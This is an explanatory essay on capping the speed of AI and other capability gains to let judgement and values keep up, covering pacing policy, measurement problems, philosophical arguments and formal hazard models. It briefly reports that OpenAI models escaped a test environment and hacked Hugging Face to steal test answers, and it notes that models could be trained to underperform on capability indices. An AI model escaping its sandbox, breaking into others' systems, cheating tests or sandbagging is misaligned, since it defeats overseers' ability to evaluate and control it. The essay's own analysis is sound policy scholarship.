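# Limiting the speed of capability gains so that judgement can keep up

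## What a limit on the speed of capability gains is

A limit on the speed of capability gains caps how much an agent's abilities may grow in a given period. The agent can be an AI system, an institution such as a bank or an army, or a person who takes a drug or uses an implant to think better. People who want such limits worry that power can grow faster than the judgement that directs it.

The cosmologist Max Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, described this as a race between the growing power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it. For most of history, on Tegmark's account, lagging wisdom did little harm. People invented fire and then fire alarms, cars and then seat belts, and learned from the accidents in between. Learning from accidents doesn't work for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, because people may get only one try. Tegmark's remedy was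 to speed up the growth of wisdom. A speed limit instead slows the growth of technology's power, which may not have the same effect. If people learn to handle a technology mainly by using it, slowing the technology also slows the learning.

### Capability, reflection, values and decisions

Capability means what an agent can bring about if it tries. Reflection means examining one's aims and the likely results of one's actions before using new power. Value preservation means that an agent keeps its aims as it gains capability, except for changes it would endorse on reflection. Decision quality is how well decisions turn out by a standard set beforehand, such as errors, losses or accidents.

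Suppose a developer retrains a coding agent to work alone for days instead of hours. The developer does most of the reflecting, by testing the agent and asking what it might do with the extra time alone. The agent's values have survived if it still leaves other people's computers alone once it has the skill to break into them. The developer might measure its decision quality by counting harmful actions in a thousand test runs.

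Suppose a farmers' bank buys a rival and doubles its lending. Its directors reflect by asking what the extra lending is for and how a recession would affect it. The bank's aims have survived if it still serves farmers, or has stopped for reasons its members accept. The share of loans that go bad measures how good its decisions are. An enhanced person might be a surgeon on a drug that cuts the need for sleep to four hours. The surgeon reflects by considering what to do with the extra time and what not to give up for it. The surgeon's values have survived if, a year later, the old attachments remain or the surgeon's earlier self would have approved of the change. Complication rates measure how good the surgeon's decisions are.

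Values and the quality of decisions can change independently. The bank could keep all its aims and still lend terribly, and the surgeon could operate superbly while pursuing ambitions their earlier self would have hated. Evidence that slower growth reduces errors is therefore not yet evidence that it protects values.

### Rates, levels, pauses and conditions

If C(t) is an agent's capability in year t, a rate limit requires that C(t+1) − C(t) never exceed some amount r. It allows the agent to reach any level eventually, provided it does so slowly enough. A level cap requires that C(t) stay below some ceiling L, however fast it grows. A pause is a rate limit with r set to zero for some period. A condition forbids the agent to pass L until it has met some test, regardless of how much time has passed.

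The 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) called for a prohibition that would hold until two conditions were met: "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Meeting them might take five years, or might never happen. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) gave a company's version of such a condition, under which OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

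In practice these overlap. A ceiling that rises on a timetable is a rate limit. A safety test that takes six months to run also limits the rate, until somebody automates it. The word "pacing", which became the usual term in 2026, covers both. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the word in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He also proposes limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, but his definition is mostly a condition.

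Two people who support pacing can still disagree about what should happen when safety tests go well. Under a safety condition, a developer with strong evidence of safety may go as fast as it likes, whereas a rate limit still holds it back. That delay is wasteful if safety testing was the only thing that needed time, but useful if legislatures and the public need time as well.

### The trouble with units

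To enforce a level cap, a regulator only needs to know whether a model ranks above the line, but a rate limit requires a scale for measuring how far apart two models are. Suppose one model's test score rises from 20% to 30% and another's from 80% to 90%. The gains are equal in percentage points, but the odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.7 for the first model and 2.25 for the second. Neither scale is the true one, so lawmakers would have to choose which to use.

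Compute, the chips and electricity behind AI models, is the easiest thing to count, and limits on it have a separate literature, but it is an input to capability gains. The AI Futures Project points out that even if a company had to use all its compute to serve customers, human researchers would keep making its models more efficient to run. It also finds that holding research to a constant share of compute adds most of the extra time early, at low capability levels, when the group would rather have it late.

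Test scores measure capability more directly. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many tests, such as the one from the research group Epoch AI. A company that wants to go faster could train its models to underperform on the index, though the Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. Also, once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores no longer reflect further gains.

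The length of the tasks a model can complete sounds more like a proper measure, since it is given in hours. The nonprofit METR measures a task by how long it takes a human expert, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how imprecise these estimates can be. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 managed tasks of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The increase from five hours could therefore have been anything from almost nothing to thirteenfold. If a law had allowed one doubling in that time, nobody could have determined from these estimates whether Anthropic had broken it.

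METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Measuring capability by task length also favours work that a computer can mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A limit set in hours of coding would not capture changes in judgement.

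That leaves the speed-up of AI research, which is probably the quantity that worries people most. The best outside attempt to measure it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. A regulator who used this unit would depend on the company for the measurement.

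A limit can also apply to risk instead of capability. The AI Futures Project's ideal regime would hold companies to a roughly 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The group concedes that such estimates are subjective and that companies would pressure the assessors. Nobody can yet measure speed-up or risk directly, so any law that could be enforced soon would probably limit something inspectors can check, such as compute or dates, even though these track capability only loosely.

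### Four links

The case for a speed limit is a chain, and each link can break separately:

1. The limit really slows capability, and not just the thing it counts.
2. People, or the agent itself, spend the time gained on reflection.
3. That reflection improves values or decisions.
4. The improvement is worth more than the delay costs.

Better algorithms could break the first link even if everyone obeys the law. A developer could break the second by spending the extra months on products or on stockpiling data for the next training run. The third fails if a safety board meets every week of a delay and approves exactly what it would have approved on day one. Delay also does harm whenever the technology would have helped, which bears on the fourth link. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

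Someone who gives each link an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier links hold, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance. Evidence for one link doesn't support the others, and most studies cover only one or two. Later sections examine these links.

### How the idea reached AI policy

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed a temporary stop above the level of a particular model, rather than a limit on how fast capabilities grow.

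Two months later, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a true rate limit in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They said the leading developers could agree, backed by a new international organisation, that growth in frontier capability be "limited to a certain rate per year". They gave no unit or number for this rate, but said tracking compute and energy use could help an inspectorate for the most powerful systems. They also thought stopping superintelligence outright would take something like global surveillance.

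Little came of the suggestion for three years. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 anyway, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. The second and third links matter here because extra time is useful only when there is something to learn in it.

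The situation changed when AI began to do AI research. If better models speed up the development of their successors, the speed of progress depends on how capable models already are, and the people overseeing it have less time at each step. The extreme case, in which AI systems develop successive generations by themselves, is called recursive self-improvement.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* addressed this prospect. Its signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or propose a particular speed. The site showed 1,171 names soon after publication, and Willison later recorded 1,324. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early tally in which signatories made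 up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Those percentages understate the support at the top of these companies. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

The timing helped, because OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

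Critics quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* asked why China would wait, and why companies that wanted to slow down did not do so. The letter's reply to the second question is that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing alone, but it has less of a reply to the first. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the letter from the other side, in comments that Mowshowitz reprints, for playing down the danger of extinction.

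In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter by asking for a slowdown. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the "drastically faster" progress since about the summer. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common standards and limits among companies in democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

Company figures from the same autumn bear on the claim about speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an estimate of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company's model, Claude, led about a quarter of this research in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while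 a person supervises, and Claude itself did the rating. At OpenAI, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail at three-quarters of the harder coding jobs involved in running models.

These numbers measure activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as these numbers, since research has other bottlenecks. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is the better guide to speed, though its interval is wide.

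People who agree that speed is a problem have not settled who should control it or how slow is slow enough. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed speed limits in an outline for legislation and announced some voluntary delays, but still called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

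In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international deal. His position stems from a disagreement with Amodei about how long reflection takes. Amodei believes that one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

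## Arguments that values and judgement need time to catch up

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long reflection takes, but both assume that it takes some time and that people judge better after it. The assumption that reflection improves judgement is the third step in the argument. Philosophers and AI researchers have defended it mostly with analogies and thought experiments, which can make it plausible but can't show how large the benefit is.

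In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shares Tegmark's worry that wisdom lags behind power. Turning this worry into a case for slowing down requires explaining why wisdom would lag.

### Values outside the conditions that formed them

In two posts from December 2018, listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that human values share a weakness with machine-learning systems. These systems learn from examples and often fail on inputs that don't resemble them. Similarly, people's gut feelings about right and wrong come from a narrow range of experience. If AI quickly gives people enormous power, or puts them in situations nobody has met before, those feelings may be close to random.

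One of Dai's examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious. The player has to decide whether it is wrong to switch the game off, and whether it matters if the game is saved first with no intention of resuming it, or if an identical copy is running on another machine. Leaving the game on forever isn't a safe default either, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

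People can also reason explicitly and notice when they are confused. Explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but points out that both can be wrong in the same direction, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Dai cites Nazism and cults as examples of people exploiting these weaknesses without AI.

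A more basic objection is that values can't be mistaken, since people judge mistakes by them. Dai replies that it seems wrong to treat someone's random reactions as their real values and then maximise them. The argument also works with the weaker claim that people would later disown some of those reactions.

Slowing down helps with only part of this problem. If values fail because a situation is new, meeting new situations gradually gives people a chance to adjust. But Dai also worries about inputs designed to fool people, such as an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. In machine learning, an input that fools a system can be almost identical to one it handles well, so the world may not have to change much, or quickly, before manipulation works. Dai also thinks attackers have the easier job, because someone training an AI to persuade can check whether the target now holds the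 desired opinion, while a defender has to train an AI to tell manipulation from useful information, which is much harder to test.

Dai's underlying complaint is that AI may accelerate technology more than it accelerates moral philosophy. A general speed limit fixes this only if moral progress depends mainly on how much time passes. If people would work out how to treat digital minds after twenty years of debate, whatever computers can do in the meantime, then slower AI means they face fewer new situations during those years. But if they need AI's help with the philosophy, the limit delays that help as well as the problem.

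Dai's own suggestions are about how to design AI rather than how fast to develop it. One is to build an AI whose final aim is defined by what a group of people would want after reflecting in safe, familiar surroundings. Such an AI might recover the right aim even if actual people's values had gone wrong.

### Enhancing minds and enhancing morals

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) trace the lag between people's values and their technology to evolution. For most of history, humans lived in groups small enough for everybody to know each other, with tools that affected only their surroundings. Now a few states can destroy the world with nuclear weapons, and Persson and Savulescu expect perhaps millions of people to gain comparable power this century. They doubt that education will be enough to prevent disaster, so they want researchers to look for drugs or genetic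 changes that make people more altruistic and fair, an approach they call moral bioenhancement.

Their argument depends on it being easier to harm people than to help them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox ran for ten years and had to reach every country. They argue that deliberately releasing the virus at the world's major airports could kill as many people as the campaign saved, and much faster. Staying alive depends on many conditions, and an attacker only has to remove one. If they are right, giving everybody more power makes the world more dangerous even when nearly everybody uses it well.

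Suppose a million people can make a deadly virus and one in 100,000 of them would release it. That is ten people, and a moral improvement that halved the share would still leave five. More reflection by everyone else does little good unless it helps them find and stop those few. But limiting how fast people gain the ability to make such a virus would reduce the danger directly, even if nobody reflected at all. So this argument can support a limit without relying on the second and third links.

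Persson and Savulescu's 2011 paper explicitly rejects putting cognitive enhancement (drugs, implants or genetic changes that help people think) on hold until moral enhancement is ready, though critics often took them to want this. They do hold that technological progress has been for the worse overall since it gave people the means to end life on Earth, as long as people can't handle those means responsibly. But finding a moral treatment will take a lot of science, so they would rather speed up research and steer some of it towards morality.

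In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the philosopher John Harris argues that the only reliable ways to improve people's morals are upbringing, education and enhancements that improve thinking in general. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the aims of improving thinking and improving morals can't be cleanly separated, because thinking well already requires some moral goods. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, raise the practical objection that delaying cognitive enhancement would delay moral enhancement as well.

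Persson and Savulescu have since moved somewhat closer to Harris's view, saying in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning. Harris's reply is strongest for people who mean well but misjudge the facts or the consequences. It is much weaker for the ten people with the virus, who might only become better at making it.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) argues that if people are as morally defective as Persson and Savulescu think, defective people will design the enhancement programme. A speed limit on capability gains has the same problem, since legislators whose judgement hasn't caught up would have to write it.

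### Small steps and large ones

According to *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities within or just beyond the present human range, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Someone who changed that much might find their earlier life boring and irrelevant, and would lose the attachments that made them who they were. The enhanced person might be happy about this, but Agar thinks people should judge the change by the values they hold now. He also fears that radically enhanced people would treat everyone else as people now treat laboratory animals.

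Brennan tries to turn Agar's proposed cap on the level of ability into a limit on the rate of gains. A society could make a moderate improvement, wait until the new range of abilities had become normal, and then make another. Twenty-five successive gains of 10% would multiply an ability nearly elevenfold without anyone taking a radical step. Brennan also requires each person's change to stay moderate relative to their baseline at about age two. Large gains would therefore have to come before birth or in early childhood, when a child has few settled values to lose.

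Slow change protects individuals because it is spread over generations, so no adult's values are suddenly disrupted. But the last generation may have little in common with the first. If each generation keeps 90% of its parents' values, about 35% remain after ten generations. Every generation might approve of the next without the first approving of the last. Whether that counts as preserving values depends on whose approval matters.

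Modest interventions can also disturb people. Some patients develop new traits and feel unlike themselves after deep brain stimulation, in which doctors implant electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Brennan answers that these patients wanted relief from symptoms and didn't expect a change of character, whereas people seeking enhancement could prepare for one. Preparation may well help, but Brennan concedes that the data to test this don't exist yet.

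### An agent that changes itself

An AI that can rewrite itself, or design its own replacement, has a reason to keep its goals. Suppose its only goal is a healthy forest. It will choose the change or successor it expects to be best for the forest, and a successor that pursued timber instead would probably leave the forest worse off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008 and concluded that agents with very different goals would all tend to protect those goals. There are exceptions, such as an agent that doubts its goals and wants to improve them, or one that could save more forest by agreeing to pursue timber as well.

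An agent that has a reason to keep a goal may still fail to keep it. The agent builds a successor to do things it can't do itself, so it can't foresee everything the successor will do. It has to rely on tests, its knowledge of the design, or mathematical proof.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. Such an agent would like to prove that everything its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent mathematical system strong enough to reason about proofs can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. The agent can therefore fully trust only a successor that reasons in a weaker system, so each generation's system is weaker than the one before. An agent that accepts high probability instead of proof avoids this problem but takes a small risk with every change.

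Splitting a change into smaller steps may reduce or increase the total risk. For example, an agent might take an upgrade that would have a 20% chance of corrupting its goals if made all at once, and split it into ten equal steps.

| How the risk of one step depends on its size | Risk per step | Risk over all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 2% | about 18% |
| In proportion to the square of its size | 0.2% | about 2% |
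| A fixed 5%, however small the step | 5% | about 40% |

Nobody knows which row of the table best fits advanced AI. The table also leaves out time. Waiting between steps helps only if the agent, or the people overseeing it, can use the wait to find and undo a mistake before it affects the next step. At present developers make most of the changes to their models, by retraining them, so the table's calculations apply to developers' checks too.

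### Improving values: the long reflection

An agent that preserves its goals perfectly also preserves any errors in them, and human values may contain many. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the argument that natural selection shaped some values in ways that give people reason to distrust them. They think anyone trying to align AI has to address this argument.

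The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion from history. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery. People today probably hold views just as bad without knowing it. MacAskill told the podcast host Wiblin in February 2026 that locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future would risk making such errors permanent.

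Preserving values and improving them can call for opposite policies. A government that wanted to preserve its citizens' values would keep their surroundings familiar and protect them from disturbing arguments. To improve those values, it would have to let them hear those arguments. People who hold the old values can see an improvement as corruption, as many Athenian slaveholders would have seen abolition.

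MacAskill proposes improving values through a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Then perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would at first keep the final judgement. Because civilisation might last for billions of years, MacAskill compares the wait to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. Ord adopted the idea as the middle phase of a strategy, described in *What is existential security*, that begins with reaching safety and ends with fulfilling humanity's potential.

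The long reflection gives less support to limits on capability than its name suggests. MacAskill places it after people have gained far more intelligence and technological power, and he lists higher IQ and better empirical knowledge among the things that would help. His plan delays irreversible actions but lets capability grow first. AI policy has to deal with the period before humanity reaches safety, and that period needs a separate argument. MacAskill has started on this in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), where he complains that almost nobody has described a good world after superintelligence.

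In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices point the same way, and within a few decades their combined effect is too hard to undo. A long reflection would have to prevent such change for centuries, which he says would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

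Hanson's objections are much weaker against a delay of a few years in one industry, and Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. The worry about vetoes still applies, because a determined minority could withhold the consensus and public support that the 2025 statement on superintelligence requires.

*Long reflection* advocates also assume that people given time will think well. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* disputes this. It argues that people who misunderstand the world do badly in war, trade and engineering, so these activities encourage habits of careful thought that also help in moral philosophy. Without growth, people could gain only at others' expense, so they would put their effort into politics and use moral arguments as weapons. The essay offers little evidence beyond mentions of Japan's centuries of isolation and the state of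 modern universities. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would make values worse during the period meant to improve them.

The researcher Lukas Gloor makes a different criticism in the passages that MichaelA collects. He argues that careful, modest people who were willing to change course would already have avoided most bad futures, so a plan that depends on such people being in charge helps most in the situations where it is least needed.

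### Collingridge's dilemma

MacAskill wants people to reflect before they act, but some consequences appear only afterwards. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town in 1900 could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but had little reason to. Later it had good reason to, but by then it had suburbs that nobody could live in without a car.

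Collingridge didn't expect forecasting to get much better. He recommended keeping technologies easy to correct instead, for example by avoiding dependence on a single design.

A speed limit helps with Collingridge's dilemma if it delays dependence on a technology more than it delays knowledge of its effects. Slowing adoption can do this, because the first thousand users of an AI agent may reveal most of its faults, while dependence grows with every further million. A ban on building the agent delays both equally, so people face the same choice later with no more evidence. Amodei's doubts about a slowdown in 2023 are consistent with this reasoning. Collingridge's argument therefore favours slow deployment over an early pause. It supports slow deployment less strongly where the first serious failure could be irreversible, or where dangerous behaviour appears before any customer has access.

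### From needing time to imposing a limit

Even if values and judgement need time, a limit might not provide it in a useful form. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, discusses both sides in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026). He starts from the point that at each stage of AI development, people have to learn how to make the next stage safe, which takes time even if AIs do most of the research. He wants society to "build the brakes" so that it can slow down if evidence of danger gets stronger. With ideal coordination, he would expect several years of restraint, despite the benefits people would miss in the meantime.

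How much time is needed depends on what people plan to do with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to use it to make human researchers intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects any method that works on biological brains to take more than a decade. Copying whole human brains into computers would produce faster researchers, but he thinks the technology is far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. He prefers to have AIs do the safety research.

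Researchers would need capable AIs and a lot of compute during a slowdown, and a complete shutdown would take both away. Carlsmith would therefore combine rules for stopping development with rules for approving the next step. He pictures repeated checks at each level of capability instead of one long pause after which the race resumes, much as a drug company needs approval for each new drug.

Carlsmith notes that other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, continue during a delay, and that the biological threat may grow as AI spreads the relevant skills. A freeze on new capabilities would not remove existing models that can manipulate people. If Dai is right about manipulation, people's values could get worse even during a pause.

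Carlsmith worries most about the power of whoever enforces the limit. He thinks this is manageable within one country, where a regulator could approve AI models without owning them, just as the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. Rival states have no neutral regulator. International inspectors might have to see an American model's most valuable secrets to judge whether it was safe, and Washington would assume that some inspectors would leak them to Beijing. Governments might merge their projects, or one country might use military superiority to hold everyone else back. Either way, very few people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

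Better algorithms make enforcement harder still. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developer's compute would catch up in a little over two years if the leader paused. Preventing secret research on algorithms would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds "extremely scary in itself".

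In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow sees a similar danger in moral enhancement. He argues that whoever administers it holds power over the people who receive it, and that a technology for shaping behaviour is more likely to do harm than good. Whoever enforces limits on AI would have less intimate power, but over many more people. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He also points out that unrestrained AI development could concentrate power in a company or government too.

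The force required depends partly on what the rivals want. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one's own country races alone, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither races. Each country has a reason to race if it expects the other to. If it expects the other to hold back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Rivals who both saw the odds this way would need reassurance that the other would hold back more than they would need the threat of punishment. A government that did not believe in the danger would still race, and if democracies held back, an authoritarian state could then gain a lasting advantage.

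Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, but he doubts it could do so for decades. A few years might be enough for AIs to make real progress on safety research, but it would be far too short for enhanced humans to grow up and take over the work, or for MacAskill's ten thousand years of philosophy.

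## Formal models of the best speed

Carlsmith's example of two racing countries leaves out time, so it can't show how fast a country that holds back should go. Several economists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have built models that include time, and in most of them development can be too slow as well as too fast. The models mainly address the fourth link in the case for a limit, whether the improvement justifies the delay. They assume that a limit slows capability gains. The modeller also chooses how much safety improves with time, so the models can't be evidence that it improves.

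### State hazard and step hazard

A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is lower than H because the catastrophe can happen only once. A 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

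Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished two sources of hazard. State hazard builds up with the time spent at a given level of capability. Countries that keep nuclear missiles on alert, for example, run some risk of accidental war every year, even if they never build another missile. Step hazard comes with each advance, however long the advance takes, as with the first test of a new kind of weapon.

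Suppose an AI developer must pass through ten levels of capability. Each month spent at a level adds 0.01 of state hazard, and each move to the next level adds 0.02 of step hazard.

| Speed | State hazard | Step hazard | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month per level | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Two months per level | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Two months per level, with protection that halves both hazards | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18% |

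Halving the speed doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so slowing down alone increases the total hazard. It helps only if people use the extra months to build protection, such as better ways to align models or catch misuse. Here the protection has to cut both hazards by a quarter to offset the longer exposure.

These sums cover the whole rise in capability. Over a fixed period, such as the next ten years, slowing down can reduce risk without any new protection, because it postpones the most dangerous levels. Persson and Savulescu's worry about people who could make a deadly virus supports a speed limit for this reason. But unless people stop for good, they still reach those levels later, and at the slower pace they spend longer at them.

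### When faster growth is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply this accounting to the whole of civilisation. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so faster growth lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. If technology never becomes safe enough, however, a catastrophe comes sooner or later at any speed. Stopping forever also leads to catastrophe, since even a small constant hazard eventually adds up. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repeats of the century would presumably end in disaster.

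Speed helps only slightly in their main simulation. With a present hazard of 0.1% a year, a sudden leap ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

For step hazard, which they call transition risk, the result depends on how sharply the hazard rate rises with speed. If the hazard rate is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, the total hazard of covering a given distance is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard and halves the number of months, so the total stays the same. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, and when ζ is one half, it cuts the total by 29%.

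AI probably brings both kinds of hazard. With ζ equal to 2, one unit of progress at speed v carries a hazard of a/v + bv, where a is the state hazard and b is the step hazard. The best speed is v = √(a/b), where this total is smallest. If the state hazard is four times as large, the best speed doubles. It falls to zero only if standing still is perfectly safe. A passage from a later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), makes the same point for any hazard that rises more than proportionally with speed. In the abstract of that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". A positive best speed could still be far below the present speed of AI development, and comparing the two would require values for a and b.

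Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth should help because richer societies spend more on safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. The hazard can therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. This secures a real chance of lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough and governments respond roughly as they should. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse the conclusion.

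They also give the best counterexample to their own argument. In it, safety policies improve with time, regardless of technology, so the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard stays finite and civilisation may survive. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This is a mathematical version of Tegmark's race between wisdom and power. Whether slowing down is wise therefore depends partly on whether judgement improves with wealth and technology or just with years of practice and debate, as in the earlier question about digital minds.

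Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed also applies only when all technologies speed up together. A limit on AI slows one industry and leaves most others alone. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of all technologies.

### How long to wait for safety

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. He compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

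In the simplest version, people either launch now or never. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Never launching gives people an expected q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. Launching now, with a probability x of killing everyone, gives them (1 − x)q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

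Bostrom assumes a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is what people would have if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If quality of life is the same in both cases, launching is better under the formula at any risk of extinction below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

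People can also wait while the risk falls. Say it starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p = p₀e^(−rt). Ignoring quality of life, consider waiting a moment longer, dt. Everyone gets dt more of ordinary life. The risk falls by rp·dt, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1/m₁ years of life. But a fraction m₀·dt of people die during the wait, and each of them loses the (1 − p)/m₁ years that a launch would have given them on average. Waiting pays as long as

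1 + rp/m₁ > m₀(1 − p)/m₁, or equivalently p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

When the risk falls to that threshold, further delay loses more life than it saves. The next table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%, using Bostrom's death rates.

| Share of the risk that safety research removes each year | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
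| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

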